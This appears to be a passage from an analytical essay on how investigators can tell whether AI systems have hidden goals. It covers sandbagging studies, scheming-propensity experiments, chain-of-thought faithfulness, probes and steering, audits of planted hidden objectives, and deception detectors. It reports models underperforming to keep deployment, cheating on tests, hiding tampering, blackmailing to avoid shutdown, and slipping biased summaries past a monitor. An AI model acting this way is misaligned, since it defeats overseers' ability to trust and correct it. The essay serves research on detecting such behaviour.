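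One of the investigators replied that the prompt might explain the difference, because a rule against deploying high scorers is more confusing than the other consequences when the prompt begins by asking whether the model can be deployed. Schoen then produced results from prompts without that opening, with 200 runs for each version. With many of these prompts, o3 still underperformed to avoid losing its deployment or its knowledge, but the effect was not statistically significant for any of the other consequences.

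The investigator accepted that this answered the objection, and had already said that the original conclusion about o3 was too strong. But the investigator still thought it mattered that both changes had worked on o3, because they were designed for R1 and nobody had kept adjusting them until o3 behaved. Schoen gave this result no weight because he thought some change of wording would remove almost any misbehaviour. He claimed only that confusion doesn't explain all of o3's underperformance, which the investigator found plausible.

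Schoen's results are good evidence that o3 responds to particular consequences. They don't show whose interests it is serving when it avoids them, since a model might protect its deployment because it thinks the user wants to deploy it. The method can also mislead, because an investigator who had relied only on the two changes would have cleared o3 of something it may have been doing.

### From anecdotes to experiments

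Both disputes concern a few situations that researchers designed to bring out bad behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share, with 1970s research on whether apes could learn human language. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory. They warn AI researchers against repeating these mistakes.

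Today's models may still have hidden goals, just as the hotel owners may have been prejudiced even if the study of them was flawed. But the comparison does suggest what better evidence would look like, and the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and his colleagues wrote their paper, has since tried to collect some.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of a situation to see which made models act against people's wishes. In one of their 11 settings, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

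They call six of the features strategic because these should matter to a system that is pursuing a goal of its own:

- whether the prompt gives the system a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the people want
- whether anyone plans to replace or restrict the system
- whether people will review what it does
- whether the forbidden act would work
- whether its reasoning is private

Three of the other six factors are instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, to act independently or consult people, and to reason in a particular way. The remaining three are the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the labels the model puts around its reasoning. A model with a hidden goal should behave badly more often when there is a conflict or a threat, and less often when someone is watching or the act would be pointless. There is no clear prediction for how the date would affect it.

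Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature with a formula like the one Walker and colleagues used for people who obey instructions:

P(act) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂))

Here b reflects how often a given model misbehaves in a given setting, and each c is the effect of one feature. These effects multiply the odds. Doubling the odds raises a rare behaviour from 1 percent to about 2 percent, or a common one from 33 percent to 50 percent.

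The models hardly ever misbehaved at first, so the investigators had to adjust the scenarios, which risked biasing the results. If you keep adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, the model will probably behave better even if the threat had no effect, because you had selected an unusually bad combination of details. To avoid this, the investigators tested random combinations of the features while making their adjustments.

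To measure how strategic the behaviour was, the researchers compared how well the strategic features predicted it with how well the other features did. Suppose the strategic features alone improve the predictions by 60 points, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic features then add 60 points on their own and 50 when added to the others. The average is 55, so their share of the 100-point improvement is 55 percent. For most of the 17 models with clear enough results, the actual share was between 30 and 70 percent, and on average it was slightly over half.

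That number depends on which features the researchers chose, so the individual effects are more informative. Giving a model a goal, or creating a conflict over it, multiplied the odds of bad behaviour by roughly 1.5. When either had a clear effect in a particular model and setting, the effect was in the expected direction 92 percent of the time. Telling models not to do things people would disapprove of also had a large effect, as did telling them whether to act independently. Threats and private reasoning had less consistent effects.

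Whether the forbidden act would work made little difference to the models' behaviour. This counts against a hidden goal, since a system with a goal should be less likely to act when the act won't achieve it. If Martin crossed Ruth's name off a list he knew nobody would use, a wish to keep her away would be a poor explanation. But Järviniemi and colleagues say the models may have missed the clues about whether an act would work, which were often subtler than the descriptions of conflicts and threats.

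The effect of conflict may also have innocent explanations. It was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models when a user asked for an urgent email about buying computer chips. When there was a conflict, these models often didn't send the email and asked the user for clarification, which counted as bad behaviour. A cautious human assistant might do the same. A goal also isn't hidden if the prompt gave it to the model, even if the model then pursues it too far.

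UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which summarises the study, presents the results as evidence that earlier examples of bad behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, saying that they didn't manage to build an explicit model of what the systems believe and want, and that their work provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions. Their study goes a long way towards answering the complaint about anecdotes, but Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about theory still stands.

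### Perhaps there is no goal

A model might also misbehave without pursuing any goal or misunderstanding any instruction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines the idea that as AI systems become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to explain by a single goal. It divides a system's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance measures how incoherent the errors are.

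Suppose a fair summary would contain four sentences about Ruth's suggestion. If the assistant always writes two, the bias is −2, so the error is 4 and all of it comes from bias. If it writes none half the time and eight the other half, the average is right, but the error is 16 and all of it comes from variance. If it writes one half the time and three the other half, the error is 4 + 1 = 5, and a fifth of it comes from variance.

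A hidden goal of neglecting Ruth should produce mostly bias. If most of the error is variance instead, the assistant's failures look more like industrial accidents than hostility. In a synthetic experiment, variance came to account for nearly all of the error as models grew larger. If the same is true of large models in ordinary use, investigators should expect fewer hidden goals and more accidents.

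However, bias doesn't show that the system has a goal, since software that always misspells Ruth's name would also be biased. Variance can make a goal look like confusion if the investigator mixes different situations. An assistant that neglected Ruth only when nobody would check its work would seem inconsistent over a month, though it was following a rule. The coworker can avoid this mistake by measuring variance across repeated summaries of the same meeting under the same conditions.

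### How far to trust the chain of thought

Investigators may have an AI system's written chain of thought, while the coworker had no record of what Martin was thinking as he wrote the guest list. But a chain of thought can be an incomplete or misleading record of the system's reasoning.

Investigators can learn a lot about what a model is going to do from its reasoning. In Singh and Kroiz's secret-number task, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a number using hints that were wrong 30 percent of the time, but it could also discover where the answer was stored. Whether it considered cheating in its first stretch of reasoning closely predicted whether it went on to cheat. Its later judgement of itself was much less reliable. It called looking up the answer legitimate in 80 percent of cases, but never did so when the same record was presented as someone else's.

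Like the shoppers with the stockings, models give reasons that don't match the causes of their behaviour very well. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the email, it cited protecting investors or obeying the law almost every time, and ethics 84 percent of the time. Yet removing the ethical problem reduced the warnings by 30 percentage points, about three times as much as any other single change. When the researchers made Kimi rank its motives, it did put human rights first, which agrees with the experiment. Kimi may have been better at identifying its main reason than at leaving out reasons that hardly mattered.

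Investigators can test whether a piece of reasoning affects what a model does by removing certain sentences, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether it acts differently. When Singh and Kroiz repeatedly replaced R1's sentences about who had tampered with the test, it hid the tampering significantly less often, so those sentences did affect its behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar test of models that blackmailed people, in which sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect. An investigator who had only read those sentences would probably have thought they explained the blackmail.

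A model can also reason its way to a convenient reading of its instructions. In the mathematics test, the investigators told R1 that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability. It still underperformed in about 35 percent of runs. In many of these it acknowledged what they had said, then argued that it had to score badly anyway to be deployed. Schoen expects more of this, and thinks models will often escape blame by appearing confused. He didn't use o3's reasoning in his measurements because it usually contained several conflicting explanations.

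A model's omissions are also hard to interpret. In fewer than 10 percent of runs, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that the email task might be a test, and it behaved much the same in those runs as in the rest. In the other runs, it may have been unaware of the test, or it may have noticed and not written it down. Investigators can't read the full reasoning of many models. Järviniemi and colleagues often had only a summary or nothing, so they could check only some models for awareness of testing.

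Even so, investigators would find the chain of thought hard to replace. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a tool that could perfectly answer any yes-or-no question about a model would not be enough, because somebody would still have to think of the right question. Hardly anyone would have asked whether R1 was trying to be consistent with an earlier copy of itself without reading its reasoning.

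## Can looking inside an AI system settle what it wants?

The developer of the office assistant can record the whole calculation that produced a summary, change one part of it, and see whether the summary changes. Nobody can examine Martin's brain this way to find out why he left Ruth off a list. If the assistant has a hidden objective that harms Ruth, something in the calculation should correspond to it, and the developer might find it there instead of inferring it from what the assistant writes. Representationalists have the most reason to hope for this, because they think an attitude is an inner state.

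The difficulty is knowing what the inner states mean. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* points out that researchers can inspect every component of a language model but don't yet understand the principles by which the components work together.

### Probes and steering

As a model processes each word, it produces long lists of numbers, which researchers call its activations or internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers. Suppose the developer collects the activity behind 1,000 summaries and labels each summary by whether it leaves out Ruth. A typical probe multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

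P(omission) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

Training chooses the weights and the constant b that best separate the two kinds of summary. If the probe also works on new summaries, the activity contains information about whether the assistant will leave Ruth out.

That information may have little to do with Ruth. If she usually talks about budgets, and the assistant shortens every discussion of budgets, the probe may be detecting budgets. The probe would then predict the omissions very well, but a developer who called it a hostility detector would be wrong.

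Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern v to the model's activity x while it runs, so that x becomes x + αv. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and its sign sets whether the pattern is added or subtracted. If subtracting the pattern brings Ruth's suggestions back and adding it makes them disappear, the pattern can affect the omissions. A correlation is weaker evidence because the pattern might only accompany the real cause.

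Steering can also mislead. Martin might invite Ruth after three glasses of wine, but that wouldn't show that he had left her out because he was sober. Strong steering may likewise put a model in a state it never reaches by itself. The developer would have stronger evidence if the pattern also appeared whenever the assistant neglected Ruth without steering, and if removing the pattern stopped the neglect but changed little else.

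### An agent with a bad map

Martin's slights would look the same whether he disliked Ruth or wrongly believed that parties made her miserable. A probe might help distinguish between such explanations by revealing what a system believes.

Researchers gave the language model GPT-OSS 20B text maps of mazes, 7 to 15 squares wide, and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. They could calculate the best route, so they knew when the model made a mistake. But a wrong move might mean that the model wasn't really trying to reach the goal, or that it had lost track of where things were.

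The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The resulting maps were rough, but they usually put the model and the goal near their true positions. They were less accurate about the walls. About 83 percent of the model's moves made sense on its internal map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58 percent were the best available on the internal map. Many apparent failures of motivation may therefore have resulted from false beliefs about the maze.

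The 58 percent figure calls for some caution because two of the four possible moves in an open maze usually lead closer to the goal, so some mistakes will look correct on an inaccurate map by chance. The researchers also describe their results as largely correlational. A stronger test would be to alter the internal map and see whether the model heads for the wrong square.

Another probe, meant to detect plans, predicted the next four moves correctly only about one time in ten. This is well above chance, but it reveals little about the model's intentions.

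In mazes with a key but no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up 17 percent of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. We could call this a small unwanted goal or a habit, and we can't tell which from maps of where the model thinks the key is.

### Hunting for a planted objective

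In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it on documents claiming that reward models, which developers often use to score answers during training, have strange preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy some of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also satisfied preferences that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to satisfy, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

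Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams examined internal features, searched the training data and questioned the model, among other methods. Their access clearly helped, but we can't credit looking inside alone. They could also read the documents that had created the objective, and nobody has a similar archive for Martin.

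In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such games repeatable. They built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests, or becoming defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. They then trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator, itself a language model, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

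| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and a second model that writes openings for its replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a second model that writes fragments of text for it to continue | 58.0% |

The two most successful tools in the table work by getting the model to write in unusual circumstances, without reading any internal activity. Tools that examined or changed internal activity helped with some models. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they slightly lowered the average success rate.

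Steering the models towards honesty backfired because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Grünbaum had a similar worry about psychoanalysis.

An investigator can also fail to follow up on a good internal clue. One model cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. A tool showed that a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests was active, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator would have had to think of this kind of cheating before checking for it.

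Planted objectives are useful because researchers know what they are and can count how often a tool finds them. They can then estimate how much a failed search should lower the probability that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose a developer thinks this probability is 10 percent and uses a tool that never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds 58 percent of hidden objectives, a failed search lowers the probability to about 4.5 percent. If it finds only 22 percent, which was the average across tools for the hardest group of models, the probability falls only to about 8 percent.

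The developer doesn't know which figure applies to an objective that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their brief, narrow training may have changed a small and recognisable part of each model, whereas an objective that arises during ordinary training could be more spread out. Training a model to behave a certain way also doesn't guarantee that it has an objective, since a model trained on thousands of flattering conversations may flatter without wanting anything from it.

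### Words on the tip of a model's tongue

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for thoughts that a model could put into words but doesn't. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how small changes in the model's internal activity affect its chance of saying that word, immediately or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a pattern for each word. They can then see which of these patterns are strongest in the model's activity at any given moment.

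When the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" is strong, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping it for the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, similar swaps produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time. So these patterns are often part of the model's reasoning, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

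Gurnee and colleagues then examined the model that Marks's teams had investigated. The words "reward" and "bias" were among its strongest patterns just before it answered ordinary questions, including one about 17 times 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective. This result is close to what a representationalist would hope to find.

Another result is harder to interpret. Researchers trained a different model on documents about cheating at programming tasks, then rewarded it on tasks where it learned to cheat. When someone asked it for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, the patterns for "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were strong. These patterns were already present after the model was trained on the documents, before the rewards taught it to cheat. The rewards then strengthened them, so they may reflect both what the model had read and what it was inclined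 to do.

The same method can test why a model behaves well. In a simulated office, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. While it read his emails, the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" became active, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed these patterns and others like them, it said the situation was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and refused in the rest. Some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on recognising the test, though removing the patterns may also have impaired its judgement in other ways.

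In the most useful experiment for thinking about sincere denials, a model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The model's statement about the language and its continuation of the text depended on different inner states. If the assistant's neglect of Ruth worked like the continuation, the assistant could say that it treats her fairly without drawing on whatever makes it leave her out. That would be the closest thing in a language model to Martin's sincere denial. The developer also couldn't clear the assistant just because no hostile words showed up. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned reasoning uses these patterns, and they say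 that a well-practised bad habit might bypass them.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns to the global workspace. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when many processes in the human brain can use it at once. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on this comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions influenced the research while it was under way. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

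### Desperate without sounding desperate

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for something closer to feelings. They had Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. This left a distinct pattern for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "hostile".

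They then gave the model programming tasks whose tests it couldn't pass honestly. In one transcript, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model's attempts failed, and weakened once it had cheated and passed. This might have been a coincidence, so they altered the model's internal activity directly. The model cheated about 5 percent of the time when they pushed its activity away from the pattern, and about 70 percent of the time when they pushed it towards the pattern, using changes about a tenth as large as its typical activity.

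In an example from Sofroniew and colleagues, the steered model cheats without any clear sign of desperation in its text. It writes that a test is too slow, finds a pattern in the test data, and politely takes the shortcut. An investigator who read only the text would have no reason to suspect that a representation of desperation was involved.

This doesn't show that the model was desperate in the way a person would be. The patterns respond to anybody's emotions, including the user's or a story character's. If the "hostile" pattern became active as the assistant read Ruth's suggestion, this might only mean that someone at the meeting had been rude to her. The patterns also don't persistently follow one individual's feelings. Hatred is a lasting attitude, so a burst of activity over a single sentence would be poor evidence of it, though the model can also look back at earlier parts of a conversation.

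*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises two further objections. The first is that the model has a consistent pattern for each emotion, whereas a person's brain activity varies between episodes of the same emotion. The second is that the patterns influence what the model writes but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation, as emotions do in animals. The first objection seems weak, because a machine's emotions could be more consistent than ours. The second is more serious for anyone claiming that the model has emotions, but not for someone who only wants to know why it cheated. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels them.

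### What brain scans can't tell you about Martin

In 2008 the neuroscientists Semir Zeki and John Paul Romaya looked for signs of hatred in the brain by scanning 17 people as they viewed photographs of someone they hated and of acquaintances they felt neutral about. The hated faces produced a distinctive pattern of activity. Two of the regions involved, the putamen and the insula, had also been active in studies of romantic love.

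Suppose someone scanned Martin and found the same regions active when he saw Ruth's face. Concluding that he hated her would be a reverse inference, as the psychologist Russell Poldrack called it in 2006. It reasons from brain activity back to a mental state, whereas the original study started with a known mental state and measured the activity. The more often that activity occurs without hatred, the weaker the inference.

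Poldrack illustrated this with a brain region long associated with language. In a database of published comparisons, the region was active in about 19 percent of those that involved language and about 8.5 percent of those that didn't. If you gave a task a 50 percent chance of involving language, seeing the region active should raise that to 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.085), or about 69 percent. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.3, the same as the invented figure in the coworker example for how strongly repeated slights favour hostility over carelessness.

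People often ignore this. In 2011 a marketing consultant wrote in the *New York Times* that people love their iPhones. His evidence was that the sound of one activated the insula. Poldrack and dozens of colleagues replied that the insula is active in up to a third of all brain imaging studies.

Researchers who study language models have better tools than brain scans. They can measure all of a model's activity, repeat an experiment thousands of times, and steer the model. But they still need to know how often a pattern appears when the attitude is absent, and that requires cases where they already know whether the attitude is present. Zeki and Romaya could rely on people who openly said whom they hated. A detector built from those people's scans might not work on Martin, who says he hates nobody.

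### Who decides which cases are deceptive?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to detecting deception in AI systems is that researchers have too few examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They need such examples to check whether a detector works. The paper focuses on strategic deception, where a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome.

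Smith and colleagues discuss an example much like that of the office assistant. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to grant each loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to get its preferences past the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues suspect the reflex, but say it would take more investigation to find out. Until then, nobody can say whether a good detector should flag the model.

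It can also be unclear what a model believes, for example when it is role-playing or has been told that it is a different model. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. The claim looks like a lie if Gemini still believed that it was Gemini, but the instruction may have changed its belief, in which case it was answering honestly.

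Using the chain of thought to label the examples would help where a model writes down a plan to deceive. But researchers would mislabel unwritten deception as honest, and they could end up with a detector that recognises only written plans, which they could have found by reading the chain of thought.

Planting a false belief or a lie doesn't avoid the problem either. Training a model to say false things may only give it a reflex, as in the loan example. Researchers who try to plant a belief still have to check that the model holds it, usually by looking at what the model says and does. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, the most obvious check doesn't work.

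So the labels rest largely on behaviour, the same evidence the detector was supposed to improve on. This doesn't necessarily make the detector useless. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms, but they could later trust the virus over the symptoms when the two disagreed, because it turned up in typical cases and explained why those patients were ill. Researchers who study deception in language models haven't yet agreed on a set of typical cases.

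Researchers may not find a single state inside a model that corresponds to deception. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can often make the same kind of attack without any component that represents it, because the program searches for the best move separately each turn. A model's deceptions could also arise separately. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can currently show that a detector works on strategic deception, though they don't claim that detectors will fail. A developer would need to know that a detector works before halting a product because of its alarm.

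### From active concepts to attitudes

Even a perfectly reliable method for reading words from a model's activity wouldn't show what the model wants. Suppose the patterns for "Ruth", "proposal" and "fail" are all strong while the assistant writes a summary. The assistant might want Ruth's proposal to fail, expect it to fail, or be processing someone else's prediction that it will.

In 2025 David Chalmers proposed a research programme, propositional interpretability, to fill this gap. It aims to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes to claims about the world, such as believing or wanting a claim to be true. Chalmers sets researchers the challenge of "thought logging", or keeping a running record of what a system believes, wants and intends. An entry might be "wants Ruth's proposal to fail" or "95 percent confident that the meeting is about the budget".

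To identify a system's attitudes, researchers need more than a probe. They also need a theory of what makes it true that the system has one attitude and not another. For this, Chalmers draws on the system's behaviour as well as its inner computation, whereas the usual hope for mind-reading is that evidence from inside the system would replace evidence from its behaviour.

Philosophers would still disagree about what the record describes. Smith and colleagues side with Dennett and think an explicit inner representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. Representationalists think a belief requires a suitable inner state. On either view, the developer would have to find out what the assistant does with the pattern.

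For instance, the developer could add a line to the transcript saying that the board is about to approve Ruth's proposal. If the assistant left out her suggestions because it expected the proposal to fail, it should now include them in the summary. If it wanted the proposal to fail, it would have more reason to leave them out.
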